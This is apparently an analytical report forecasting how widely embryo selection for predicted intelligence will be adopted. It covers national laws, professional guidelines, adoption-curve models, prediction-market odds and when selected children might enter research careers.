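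Even a much smaller response would matter, because about 97% of American births happen without IVF. If 1% of those couples switched to IVF to select for intelligence, they would add about as many selected children as 35% of existing IVF patients would by selecting for it. None of these surveys asked fertile people who want a child soon whether they would pay $27,500 or more and go through egg retrieval for an expected gain of about 3 IQ points. With today's IVF, the share who would do it is probably well below 1%.

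## How much do national laws speed or slow adoption?

National laws make little difference to the number of selected children today, but they could become the main limit once more parents want selection. American clinics may legally choose embryos by predicted intelligence, yet at most about one American birth in 1,800 follows polygenic screening of any kind. Most other countries with many IVF clinics allow embryo testing only to avoid serious disease or failed pregnancies. Germany, Italy and Switzerland each took between 11 and 21 years to allow embryo testing after banning it. They allowed it for couples at risk of having very sick children, and selection for intelligence is much harder to justify.

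### The rules in nine countries

| Country | Main rule | Choosing by predicted intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | No federal limit on what clinics may test for | Lawful |
| United Kingdom | Five permitted purposes, since 2009 | Unlawful |
| Germany | Ban with two exceptions, since 2011 | Unlawful |
| France | Only for grave inherited disease, since 1994 | Unlawful |
| China | Health ministry rules from 2001 and 2003 | Probably not permitted |
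| Japan | Rules of the obstetricians' society, since 1998 | Against the rules, but no law forbids it |
| Singapore | Health ministry licences for medical uses | Not permitted |
| Australia | Laws in three states, national guidelines elsewhere | Unlawful in those states, against the guidelines elsewhere |
| Israel | Health ministry rules, no statute on embryo tests | Unaddressed |

American regulators check whether a genetics laboratory reads DNA accurately, but not whether its predictions are useful. In 2024 the Food and Drug Administration issued a rule to regulate tests that laboratories develop themselves, but a federal court struck it down the following year. Abortion politics pose the bigger legal risk. In February 2024 Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under the state's wrongful-death law, and several clinics stopped IVF until the legislature gave them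 immunity a few weeks later. A similar ruling elsewhere could make it legally risky to discard embryos with low scores.

In Britain, by contrast, the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, as amended in 2008, forbids embryo testing except for five purposes. A clinic may test for an abnormality that could prevent a live birth, or for a genetic abnormality that the embryo is at particular risk of having. It may also check the embryo's sex if a serious disease mainly affects one sex, find a tissue match for a sick sibling, or establish whose embryo it is after a mix-up.

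Tests for inherited disease also need approval from HFEA, which must find a significant risk of serious illness or disability. HFEA (2026) had approved 438 conditions by January 2016 and now lists more than 2,000. Some of them, such as fragile X syndrome, mainly affect the mind. British parents can therefore avoid a severe inherited intellectual disability, but they can't choose the healthy embryo with the highest predicted IQ. In a blog post from February 2026, Thompson, in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*, explains that polygenic screening fits none of the five purposes. (Peter Thompson is HFEA's chief executive.)

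The German parliament banned embryo testing in 2011, except when the parents' genes create a high risk of serious hereditary disease or when the embryo probably has damage that would end in miscarriage or stillbirth. An ethics commission must approve each case, and a doctor who tests outside the exceptions can go to prison for up to a year. French law is about as strict. In 2021 the French parliament refused to allow even PGT-A, the chromosome test used in about half of American IVF cycles. France has revised its bioethics law three times since 1994, and *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) looks at what the next revision might change for research.

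Asian rules mostly come from ministries and doctors, who can change them without a vote in parliament. Ishii (2026) compared ten countries in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* and concluded that China and Japan probably do not permit polygenic selection, though neither country's rules mention it by name. China's ministry limits testing to single-gene disease, chromosomal disorders, sex-linked disease and congenital abnormalities. Japan relies on its Society of Obstetrics and Gynecology, whose strongest penalty is expulsion. The society expelled a Kobe doctor in 2004 for testing embryos without approval, but he went on practising. Singapore's official bioethics committee recommended in 2005 that clinics not select embryos for desired traits. The health ministry still licenses testing for medical reasons only, although 58% of Singaporeans in Haining's survey were more likely than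 not to use selection for education.

Only three of Australia's eight states and territories had laws on embryo testing in 2023 (de Souza, 2023, *Testing Embryos for IQ*). National guidelines cover the rest. De Souza thinks the laws and the guidelines both clearly exclude tests for intelligence. The University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* calls polygenic scores in general a "regulatory grey zone" because the guidelines were written for tests that diagnose a condition.

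Israel could be the first country to follow the United States. *The new frontier in assisted reproduction* contrasts Israel's "techno-enthusiasm" with Germany's caution. The government funds IVF extensively, and couples already make heavy use of genetic testing. But the health ministry restricts sex selection, so it would probably intervene if clinics began advertising selection for intelligence.

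### Travelling, or sending the data

A British couple who have the whole treatment in the United States break no British law, but they pay American prices and must travel for the egg retrieval and again for the transfer. Couples from Britain, Australia and China already make such journeys to choose a child's sex. Ng (2022) reported that European geneticists, worried that couples might also travel for polygenic scores, warned them against it in January 2022.

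It is much cheaper to have IVF at home and send only the data abroad. Two patients at Avenues, a London clinic, asked the laboratory that had counted their embryos' chromosomes for the raw genetic data and sent it to an American company for scoring. Cristina Hickman, the clinic's founder, describes this in PET's *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK*. She believed that data protection law required the laboratory to give the patients their files.

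HFEA disagrees. Its lawyers told the board in May 2026 that embryo data which cannot lawfully guide treatment is not the patient's personal data, so patients have no automatic right to the full sequence (minutes, *Authority meeting*, 2026). The board agreed to publish a clear statement of this, and HFEA is considering adding a condition to clinics' agreements with testing companies. No court has yet ruled on HFEA's reading of the law.

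The HFEA also says that a clinic acts unlawfully if it picks an embryo because of a score calculated abroad. This will be hard to enforce, because British consent forms routinely ask patients which embryo they want thawed, and patients need not give a reason. Hickman, quoted in PET's *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P*, doubts that any judge would make a woman accept a different embryo from the one she asked for. A patient can therefore use the score if she keeps quiet about it, as long as laboratories continue to release the data.

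Even when the data is available, this route works only for patients whose embryos have already had a genetic test, and most British patients don't have their embryos tested. Sending data abroad and travelling for treatment together probably account for hundreds of children born from selected embryos a year worldwide, rather than thousands.

### Professional guidelines

No US law prohibits polygenic embryo screening, so professional bodies have more influence there than legislators. All the main ones oppose it. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised against clinical use in February 2024, noting that laboratories had no agreed standards for scoring embryos. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine announced that two of its committees had found the technology not ready (ASRM, 2025). In Europe, the European Society of Human Genetics called the practice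 unproven and unethical in 2021, and the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology supports that position.

Many of the professional societies' objections concern disease and apply poorly to intelligence. ASRM points out that selection might cut a child's risk of type 1 diabetes by 35%, but that this is only 0.12 percentage points because the disease is rare. The predicted gain in IQ, by contrast, applies to every family. ESHRE objects that every embryo will have a raised risk of something, so parents can't just reject the risky ones. That is true, but parents can still rank their embryos by one trait or by a score that combines several.

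Other objections are harder to dismiss. ESHRE warns that choosing against one disease may raise the risk of another, and Ishii cites a 2022 study that linked higher IQ to a greater risk of Parkinson's disease. Nobody has followed selected children to see whether the predictions came true. ASRM also considers IVF undertaken purely for polygenic screening ethically doubtful, and large-scale adoption depends on fertile couples who would use IVF for that reason alone.

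The companies' best reply is their sibling evidence, which answers the complaint that scores can't tell brothers and sisters apart, but not the complaint about long-term outcomes. The companies have also gained some credibility from the people they hire. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes how geneticists' views split when they learned that respected colleagues were behind some of the companies.

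Egg freezing shows how much a professional society's label can affect adoption. ASRM called it experimental until 2012, according to PET's *PGT-P in the UK*. American clinics then went from a few thousand egg-freezing cycles a year to about 40,000 in 2023, though better freezing methods and employers' willingness to pay also contributed. If ASRM dropped its opposition to polygenic screening for disease, many more clinics would offer it, and patients could then get an IQ score from the same data. Over the next ten years, such a change could affect adoption more than any foreign law.

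### Parental choice and its opponents

Philosophers who defend selection start from reproductive liberty, the freedom to make one's own decisions about having children. The legal scholar John Robertson argued that this freedom includes learning about an embryo's genes, because people may use that information to decide whether to have the child. On this view, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, a government may interfere only to prevent harm. Julian Savulescu goes further, arguing that parents have a moral reason to choose, of the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life.

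Critics reply that nobody can rank whole lives, and the philosopher Michael Sandel thinks parents should receive children as gifts instead of choosing them. De Souza finds little evidence that a higher IQ would harm a child, since studies link it to better health and less schizophrenia. De Souza concludes there may be a case for letting parents test. This is a stronger argument against a ban than for public funding, because it shows only that the government lacks a good reason to interfere.

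The political objections focus more on the effects on other people. Disability advocates argue that selecting against a condition sends people who have it the message that they should not have been born. ASRM also fears that if fewer people have a disease, doctors will know less about it and funders will lose interest. Polygenic screening costs thousands of dollars and insurers don't cover it, so the children of the rich would benefit first. The memory of eugenics, which led to forced sterilisation in many countries and to mass murder in Nazi Germany, underlies all these objections. The companies' advertising has revived that memory among geneticists. Early-career researchers writing in *Nature Human Behaviour* named commercial selection for IQ as one reason for their field to confront its past, according to the University of Oxford's *Early Career Researchers Propose Ethical Best Practices*.

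These objections cause more delay in Britain or Germany, where supporters must persuade a parliament to take up an unpopular subject, than in the United States, where selection stays legal unless opponents pass a ban. The inequality objection can also support legalisation. Hickman argues that the British ban lets rich patients buy scores abroad while everyone else goes without. She therefore wants regulated screening for disease, though she opposes selection for intelligence.

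### How long bans have lasted

Germany's Embryo Protection Act took effect in 1991, and doctors understood it to forbid embryo testing. A Berlin gynaecologist tested embryos anyway and reported himself to the authorities. The Federal Court of Justice acquitted him in 2010, which led parliament to pass the present ban with exceptions in 2011. The regulations that clinics needed came into force only in 2014.

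Italy banned embryo testing in 2004. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the ban in 2012 in the case of a couple who carried cystic fibrosis, and Italy's Constitutional Court extended access to fertile carriers of serious disease in 2015. Switzerland's ban ran from 2001 to 2017 and ended only after two national referendums.

The European judges found Italy's law incoherent because it forbade the couple to test an embryo for a disease but allowed them to abort a fetus that had it. Lawyers made similar arguments in Germany. Parents who want a more intelligent child can't make this argument, because no country offers prenatal testing for predicted IQ. They would have to rely on parental freedom alone, and neither court accepted a general right to choose a child's traits.

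British experience suggests that even a well-supported change takes years. In 2015, after several years of reviews and consultation, Parliament legalised mitochondrial donation, which replaces faulty DNA outside the cell nucleus. Doctors announced the first British births from it in 2025. The HFEA proposed a broader modernisation of fertility law in 2023, but in May 2026 the government left it out of the coming year's legislative programme. Those proposals would not legalise polygenic screening, and Thompson says Parliament would have to consider embryo testing separately.

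A reasonable estimate is therefore that a country with a statutory ban would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first serious campaign for polygenic screening against disease to regular treatment. Selection for intelligence would probably come later, if at all. China, Japan and Singapore could move within two or three years if officials or doctors changed their minds.

### Would countries compete?

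A government that believed a rival was raising the intelligence of its next generation might relax its own rules or pay for selection. China is the rival usually named. Around 2013, Western magazines described the Chinese company BGI's study of about 2,000 very intelligent people as a plan to breed geniuses, but no state programme has come to light. After the scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a Chinese court sent him to prison and the government made implanting edited embryos a crime.

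Embryo selection is also too slow for a government that wants results soon. A child selected in 2030 would not finish a doctorate until the late 2050s, while a government can recruit foreign scientists or buy computing power this year. Countries seem more likely to compete for patients and investment than for clever citizens. In May 2026, HFEA staff asked the board to allow testing for additional diseases and listed the promotion of innovation as a possible benefit. The board agreed in principle. Such pressure can gradually widen medical testing, but it is unlikely to bring IQ scores into British clinics soon.

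### How much the law changes the forecast

The next table groups countries by their rules. The table includes India because of its size. India's 2021 fertility law limits embryo testing to known genetic diseases. The shares are rough estimates based on births in about 2024 and researcher counts from about 2018.

| Rule on selecting for intelligence | Share of world births | Share of world researchers |
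| --- | --- | --- |
| No specific limit: United States | 3% | 16% |
| Unaddressed or unclear: Israel, Russia | 1% | 6% |
| Excluded mainly by ministries or guidelines: China, Japan, Singapore, Australia | 8% | 30% |
| Excluded by statute: Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, India | 19% | 19% |
| All other countries | 69% | 29% |

The United States has few of the world's births but a sixth of its researchers, so its permissive laws on embryo selection matter more for research than for the world's average IQ. The effect on research is smaller than that share suggests, because many researchers in the United States were born elsewhere.

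IVF births give a better idea of what the other countries' rules prevent. China, Japan, Britain, Germany, France and Australia together have roughly 465,000 IVF births a year, about half the world total, compared with 100,000 in the United States. If all six adopted American rules and their patients used selection as often as Americans do, which is in no more than 2% of IVF births, at most about 9,000 more selected children would be born each year. If uptake reached 20%, the increase would be about 93,000. The gain per child would probably be smaller in China and Japan, where today's scores are less accurate.

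There is perhaps a 15% chance that at least one of those six countries will explicitly allow selection for intelligence by 2040, with China or Japan the most likely. An American ban by then is less likely, perhaps 10%, but would change the forecast more because it would close the only large legal market.

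## What share of births might be selected by 2040, 2050 and 2060?

In 2050, probably less than 1% of American births will come from embryos that parents chose partly for predicted intelligence. A central estimate is 0.6%, or about 22,000 children a year, compared with perhaps 500 now. By 2060 the share could be anywhere from 1% to more than 10%, depending mostly on whether fertile couples can skip egg retrieval by then. These figures come from a simple growth curve and a good deal of judgement, because the market is too young for anyone to tell from sales where it will level off.

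### The logistic curve

New products tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new customers. The logistic curve describes this pattern with three numbers:

s(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the share of births that use the technology in year t, and K is the ceiling, the share at which growth stops. The midpoint t0 is the year the share reaches half the ceiling, and k sets the speed of growth. With a ceiling of 1%, a midpoint of 2043 and a k of 0.25, the share is 0.32% in 2040, 0.5% in 2043 and 0.85% in 2050. Well before the midpoint, the share grows by about 28% a year at this k, doubling roughly every three years.

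Marketing researchers often use a close relative, the Bass model of 1969, which Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, write as

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

F is the fraction of eventual users who have already adopted. The number p measures how readily people adopt on their own initiative, and q measures how much they copy others. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve. For embryo selection, p covers couples who seek out a company themselves, and q covers couples who do it because their friends have. Copying may be weak here, since in Meyer's survey, telling Americans that most people use the service made them only slightly more willing to use it.

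Some products are never widely adopted. Langrené and colleagues give the example of the Dvorak keyboard, a 1932 design meant to be faster and more comfortable than QWERTY. Hardly anyone switched, even after computers eliminated the jamming typewriter parts that had shaped the QWERTY layout.

### Why early sales don't reveal the ceiling

Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost the same as plain exponential growth, K × e^(k(t − t0)). A higher ceiling with a later midpoint can therefore produce nearly the same early numbers as a lower ceiling with an earlier one. For example, one curve might have a 1% ceiling and a midpoint of 2043, and another a 10% ceiling and a midpoint of 2052, both with a k of 0.25. In 2030 the first gives about 1,340 American children and the second about 1,460, so a forecaster could hardly tell them apart even with perfect sales figures from the next few years.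 By 2060 the first is at 1% and the second is near 9%.

Forecasts of rooftop solar installations ran into this problem. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted a Bass model to 33 quarters of household installations and used it to predict the next five. The predictions were off by 47% on average, while those from a model of individual households' decisions were off by 16%. In the fitted Bass model, installations would peak after about 24 years, so the eight years of data covered only the early part of the curve.

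The fit is much better when most of the growth is over. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) used traditional methods to fit a logistic curve to American oil production. With data covering 85% of the curve, the margin of error on the ceiling was only 2.8%. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out that forecasts made this late are the most certain but the least useful, because little growth remains to predict.

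Early estimates of the ceiling also tend to be too low. In *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field by 80 researchers, Theodore Modis explains that fitting programs flatten the curve as early as the data allow, and that noisier data make this worse. He and a colleague ran 35,000 fits on simulated data to measure how uncertain the ceiling is at each stage of growth. Other researchers distrust any ceiling estimated before growth reaches its midpoint.

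The biologist Raymond Pearl made this kind of mistake when he fitted a logistic curve to the American censuses from 1790 to 1910 and concluded that the population would never exceed 197 million. It passed that number in the late 1960s and reached 331 million in 2020. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) shows that a different growth curve with Pearl's parameters would have predicted 317 million for 2020. His data were good enough, but using a logistic curve meant assuming a ceiling at twice the level where growth began to slow.

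Forecasters who lack a sales history usually turn to surveys or to similar products. Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, note that surveys of buying intentions overestimate adoption, and that comparisons with older products are biased because failed products leave little data behind. Comparing embryo selection with IVF and PGT-A risks this second bias because both succeeded. Including the Repository for Germinal Choice, which failed, helps correct for it.

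### Four factors

It is easier to estimate the parts of the total separately, since there is better evidence for some of them:

selected children per year = births × IVF share × share using polygenic screening × share giving weight to cognition

Suppose the United States has 3.6 million births a year, 3% of them from IVF. If 5% of IVF parents use polygenic screening and half of those give some weight to predicted intelligence, 2,700 children a year would be selected partly for predicted intelligence (3.6 million × 3% × 5% × 50%), or one birth in 1,333. The 5% is hypothetical, and today's figure is probably below 2%.

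Doubling any one of these factors doubles the result, but some can grow much more than others. The share giving weight to cognition can at most double, from 50% to 100%. Polygenic screening could grow twentyfold among IVF patients, and both changes together would bring the total to 108,000 children. After that, the number can rise only if more people use IVF.

Forecasters expect the IVF share of US births to rise slowly. In October 2025, 49 people answering Metaculus' *What percent of babies born in the US in 2029* (2019) predicted 3.18% for 2029, up from 2.8% in 2024.

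### Three scenarios for the United States

A single logistic curve assumes one wave of growth. *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies* (2023) warns that this assumption can fail when a technology grows in several waves or has a sudden breakthrough. Embryo selection could have up to three waves, each with different users, so the scenarios below add a separate curve for each new group. All the curves use a k of 0.25.

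**Existing patients.** This scenario assumes that only people who need IVF anyway use selection. IVF rises to 5% of births, which it would reach in the mid-2030s if its share kept doubling every 14 years, or in the mid-2040s if it grew linearly. If 40% of these parents use polygenic screening and half of those consider intelligence, selection for intelligence reaches at most 1% of births. The curve starts at a guess of 500 children in 2026. PGT-A spread through American clinics with a k of about 0.5, assuming it levels off at half of all cycles. The scenario uses half that k for intelligence selection because doctors' professional bodies oppose it and most patients come to a clinic for other reasons.

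**Elective IVF.** Fertile couples also start using ordinary IVF to choose an embryo. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern Branwen doubts that embryo selection could ever exceed about 10% of the American population while it requires IVF, because the procedure is so unpleasant. This figure is an impression, not a calculation. IVF already accounted for 7.3% of babies in Washington, DC, in 2022, according to USAFacts, and for more than 10% in Japan, so clinics can operate on that scale. But most of those patients had trouble conceiving, so Branwen's figure is a generous ceiling for today's technology.

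If 10% of births came from selected embryos, existing IVF patients would supply about two percentage points and fertile couples the other eight. If half of each group weighed intelligence when choosing an embryo, at most 5% of births would be selected partly for it. The projection has fertile couples reaching half their eventual share in 2055, partly because clinics would have to expand so much. Their 8% of births would be about 290,000 babies a year, nearly three times the number now born through IVF in the United States. The fertility doctor Eduardo Hariton told MDedge that the country has about 1,250 practising fertility doctors, who perform 250,000 to 300,000 cycles a year, and that existing demand would justify more than a million.

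With **laboratory-made eggs**, fertile couples could give a blood sample instead of having their eggs collected. Branwen's objection to IVF would then lose most of its force, and the larger number of embryos would raise the realistic gain to nearly 11 IQ points. Some evidence suggests that convenience matters a great deal. Vartanova and colleagues used people's ratings of 65 consumer products to predict how many households owned each one, and ease of use was the strongest predictor, ahead of usefulness and enjoyment. But household products are very different from a medical procedure, and the ratings did not help predict changes in ownership over the following three years.

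In *Forecasting the Revolution in Human Reproduction*, a Science Friday interview about his 2016 book, Henry Greely, who teaches law and genetics at Stanford, guessed that within 20 to 40 years most people in countries with good health systems would conceive in clinics. An essay in Quartz predicted that embryo selection would replace sex for "large numbers of us" within 20 years. When it was written, nearly six million IVF babies had been born, less than half the present total. About 97% of American babies are still conceived outside clinics.

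The scenario assumes that half of births eventually begin in a clinic and that half of those parents consider intelligence when choosing an embryo, so the share of births selected this way never exceeds 25%. A much higher ceiling is hard to justify because so many pregnancies are unplanned. Fertile couples are the last group to get access, around 2045, five years after the middle date for clinical use. Adoption among them reaches half its eventual level in 2065. That would be very fast compared with IVF, which took two decades to reach 1% of births.

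| Scenario | Ceiling | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing patients | 1% | 0.3% (11,000 children) | 0.9% (31,000) | 1.0% (35,000) |
| Elective IVF added | 5% | 0.4% (15,000) | 1.7% (63,000) | 4.1% (147,000) |
| Laboratory-made eggs added | 25% | 0.4% (15,000) | 2.2% (79,000) | 8.5% (308,000) |

The existing-patients scenario is the most likely of the three, but even it depends on clinics routinely offering selection, which they may not do. Most patients may also not want it. The share of births selected in 2050 has perhaps a one-in-three chance of being below 0.3%, an even chance of being between 0.3% and 2%, and a one-in-six chance of being above 2%.

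The worldwide share would be far smaller. The 31,000 American children in the existing-patients scenario would be about one in 4,000 babies born worldwide in 2050. Selection for intelligence is currently illegal in most other countries with many IVF clinics.

### Which input matters most

The 2040 estimate depends mostly on the speed of growth, k. If k is 0.15 instead of 0.25, selected births among existing patients fall from 0.3% to 0.1% of all births in 2040. If k is 0.4, they rise to 0.8%. Doubling the ceiling while keeping the same starting point and speed only raises the 2040 figure from 0.32% to 0.38%, because the market would still be far from full.

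The share in 2060 depends most on when clinics first offer laboratory-made eggs. The 8.5% in the table assumes 2040. The share would be about 17% if clinics started in 2033, the early date in this forecast, and about 4% if they started in 2055, the late date, because fertile couples would only just be getting access. The formula doesn't directly include better genetic scores. They would raise the share only by persuading more parents to take part, and a couple's gain rises slowly with the scores' accuracy.

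### Beck's forecast of a 10-point gain

The best-known published forecast in this area is Ryan Beck's estimate, in an essay for the Metaculus Journal, of the chance that genetic engineering able to raise IQ by 10 points will be commercially available by 2050. He started at 25% and raised his estimate to 49% after reviewing the research.

He considered three ways to reach 10 points with embryo selection:

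- A genetic score that explains 50% of the variance in IQ, which would need fewer embryos than the other two. He gave this a 40% chance.
- A score that explains 35% (80% likely), with at least ten embryos to choose from (90% likely). The product is 72%.
- A score that explains 20%, eggs grown from stem cells, and at least 45 embryos per couple. He gave each a 90% chance, the last on condition that the eggs work, and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is 73%.

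The formula for expected gain supports the last combination. The best of 45 embryos, ranked with a score that explains 20% of the variance, has a predicted IQ about 10.5 points above the average of its siblings.

Beck took the highest of the three results, 73%, and rounded it down to 70% because parents who also select for health will gain less IQ. He then multiplied by another 70% to account for social and political obstacles, which gives 49%.

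Parts of this calculation are too pessimistic. Beck is right that the three routes overlap too much for their probabilities to be added, but the chance that at least one works is no lower than the chance of the most likely one, and probably higher. The companies also now report scores that explain about 20% of the variance. If that requirement is treated as met, the same arithmetic gives 54%.

Beck's 70% allowance for social obstacles looks too optimistic. He gives a 90% chance that scores will work about equally well across ancestries and about an 80% chance that at least one country will permit the practice. Those two multiply to 72%, so the 70% leaves almost no room for the risk that the treatment will cost too much, although he discusses that risk at some length.

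Other forecasters are slightly more confident. By November 2025, 242 people had answered Metaculus' *By 2050, will genetic engineering techniques be available which can raise IQ* (2022). They put the chance at 58%, with the middle half of answers between 44% and 74%.

These numbers don't forecast how many people will use the treatments. The 10-point treatment could be on sale in only one country in 2050 and lead to only a few hundred births a year. In the laboratory-made eggs scenario, such a treatment has been available for a decade by 2050, but only about 2% of American births involve any selection for intelligence.

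### Prediction markets on adoption

Only 37 people had answered Metaculus' question *When will some country do widespread embryo selection for intelligence?* by January 2025. Their median answer was December 2049, and the middle half of forecasts ran from December 2038 to January 2068. They gave an 11% chance that no country would do this before the end of the century.

On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, the question *What will be the first ten countries to do widespread embryo selection* uses criteria similar to those on Metaculus. Embryo selection counts as widespread in a country of more than a million people if over 10% of a year's newborns come from embryos selected with polygenic scores for intelligence and the procedure adds at least 3 IQ points on average.

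A median of 2049 looks early. In the most optimistic scenario above, the United States passes 10% in the early 2060s. Another country could get there sooner, and one country would be enough. But to pass 10%, even Japan, with its very high IVF share, would have to select almost nine in ten of its IVF babies for intelligence. Otherwise, a country could pass 10% by 2049 only if large numbers of fertile couples used IVF. That probably requires laboratory-made eggs to arrive well before 2040 or a government to pay for selection.

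The 3-point requirement is also harder to meet than it looks. With today's scores, East Asian couples with five embryos would probably gain less than 2 points on average, after accounting for failed transfers. Traders on Manifold still favoured East Asia. In July 2025 they gave China an 87% chance of being among the first ten countries, Singapore 70%, South Korea 69% and Japan 66%. The United States was at 51%, and Britain was last of the 20 countries listed, at 17%.

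Metaculus forecasters instead favoured Singapore. In November 2025, they gave it a 25% chance of being first, compared with 16% for China (*Will Singapore be the first country to embryo select >10%*, 2022). They put China's chance of being among the first ten at 60%, far below Manifold's 87%. Such large disagreements between small groups suggest that the country odds are mostly guesswork.

Some of the short-term prediction-market prices are plainly wrong. In March 2026, Manifold's *Will 10% or more US births be selected embryos by 2030* stood at 6%. One user wrote there that it would be "completely shocking" if even 10% of American births came from IVF by then, selected or not. The true chance is close to zero, but traders have little incentive to correct the price, because betting against it would tie up play money for years for a small return. In July 2025, a market shown beside Manifold's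 *When will 100 babies be born whose embryos were selected* gave a 43% chance that more than 100,000 people would be conceived with "advanced embryo selection techniques" by 2030. The same weak incentive may explain that price. Unless "advanced" includes ordinary chromosome tests, the current rate would have to rise more than tenfold almost at once to reach that total.

Metaculus also had a median forecast of September 2029 for the birth of the hundredth baby selected for intelligence, but a hundred may already have been born.

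### What could break a smooth curve

A scandal would reduce the share of births selected most in the first few years after it. A laboratory might mix up embryos, or researchers might find that selected children have higher rates of some psychiatric disorder. If uptake among existing patients stopped growing for five years from 2035, the share in 2040 would be 0.12% instead of 0.32%. By 2060 the share would be almost what it would have been without the scandal, if parents' trust recovered fully.

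A ban would lower the ceiling on the share of births that could be selected. In May 2025 Manifold traders saw a 23% chance of "significant legal action" against embryo selection in the United States by 2028, but that phrase could cover a lawsuit over advertising. An outright American ban by 2040 is less likely, perhaps 10%. Pressure for one could come from the right as well as from disability advocates. The Heritage Foundation, one of America's most influential conservative think tanks, attacks the technology in *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*.

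Subsidies for IVF would tend to increase selection. If public funding or employers' insurance raised IVF to 8% of American births instead of 5%, the ceiling for existing patients would rise from 1% to 1.6%. But if the funding came with restrictions like Japan's on optional tests, it could reduce selection even as IVF grew.

Parents might also wait for a better technology. Langrené and colleagues describe Norton and Bass's extension of the Bass model, in which each new generation of a product takes customers from the one before. A 28-year-old who expects laboratory-made eggs within five years has good reason to wait, because she might then gain 11 points without egg retrieval instead of 3 points with it. A 38-year-old can't safely wait, and most current IVF patients are closer to her position. Waiting would therefore mainly reduce elective IVF during the 2030s. If the new eggs arrived on time,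 many of the couples who had waited would start treatment within a few years of one another. If the eggs were repeatedly delayed, some would have their children without any selection.

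## When would selected children become researchers, and how much would they add?

A child selected as an embryo in 2026 could be doing research in the 2050s, but selection would probably not raise the number of highly intelligent people in the American workforce by 1% until about 2085. Uptake is slow at first, and each year's new graduates replace only a small part of the workforce. If laboratory-made eggs arrive early, the 1% increase could come in about 2070.

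### From embryo to doctorate

If a couple chooses an embryo in 2026, the child will be born in 2027 and turn 31, about the typical age of a new American PhD, in 2058. Biomedical scientists then wait another decade to run their own laboratories. Those with PhDs are about 42 on average when they win their first R01, the US National Institutes of Health's standard grant for an independent project.

| Embryo chosen | Born | Aged 25 | Aged 31 | Aged 40 |
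| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 2027 | 2052 | 2058 | 2067 |
| 2040 | 2041 | 2066 | 2072 | 2081 |
| 2050 | 2051 | 2076 | 2082 | 2091 |

A few people become researchers much younger. The mathematician Terence Tao scored 760 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT at age eight and had a PhD by 21. But a gain of 3 IQ points, the realistic figure for selection today, won't make an ordinary student advance that quickly, so 25 is a sensible earliest age for most selected children to start contributing to research.

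### The age of greatest achievement

The economist Benjamin Jones collected the ages at which Nobel laureates and famous inventors made their great advances during the 20th century. According to NBER's *Great Inventions Come Later in Life*, only 7% of the advances came by the age of 26, while 42% came in their thirties, 30% in their forties and 14% after 50. *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates* gives similar average ages for prize-winning work: 37.9 in physics, 41.0 in chemistry and 41.6 in medicine.

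Those averages cover more than a century, and the typical age has risen. Before 1905, about two-thirds of laureates did their prize-winning work before 40 and about a fifth did it before 30, according to Kellogg's *Scientific productivity increases with age* (2011). By 2000 almost nobody did it before 30, and in physics only about 19% did it by 40. Jones thinks the age has risen because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. If he is right, people born in 2027 may do their best work in their mid-forties, in the early 2070s.

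New fields are an exception because there is less to learn. In physics, the share of prize-winning work done by people under 30 peaked at 31% in 1923, when quantum mechanics was new. Deep learning was similar in the early 2010s. Ilya Sutskever was 25 in 2012, when he built AlexNet with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, who was 64. This image-recognition system persuaded many computer scientists to take neural networks seriously. A selected child who joined a field that new might make a major contribution before 30. But by the 2050s AI research will be about a century old, and people may not be doing most of it.

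Nobel laureates are also a tiny and unusual group. Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans instead examined the careers of 12.5 million scientists, in a study that Pittwire (2026) describes. They used a measure called the disruption index:

D = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of the older work it cites, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the older work. A paper scores near 1 if it replaces what came before it. As scientists aged, they wrote fewer disruptive papers and more that combined existing ideas in new ways. The papers they cited also got older, by about a month for each year the scientist aged. Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman (2021), in *Invention and the Life Course*, found a similar pattern in patents. As inventors aged, their patents became less disruptive and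 were cited by fewer later patents, while the patents of those who worked alone became more original.

If young researchers do more to overturn old ideas, selected children would affect science sooner than we would expect from their numbers. But it is unclear whether the disruption index measures this. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that innovative papers need not displace older ones, since sociologists still routinely cite Marx and Durkheim. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) confirms that the index declines with age but argues that it mostly reflects how far a paper generalises earlier ideas, rather than whether it founds a new line of research.

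Some of the decline may also be social. Evans suggests in the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that famous scholars come under pressure to return to the work that made them famous. The decline also varies between people. Scientists who work in many fields stay more disruptive throughout their careers than specialists do, though they publish less, according to *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026). Brandeis' *The age of invention* reports that 22% of people filing their first patent were over 50. The Nobel ages are therefore a better guide than the index, and 40 is a reasonable central age for a major contribution.

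We should be able to tell earlier than that how selected scientists are doing. Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers ‘almost never happens’* (2026) reports on 320,564 scientists who had been publishing for at least 25 years. Very few of those who published little between their fifth and fourteenth years in research ever rose to the top. For scientists born in 2027, that period would end in the late 2060s.

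### How slowly a workforce changes

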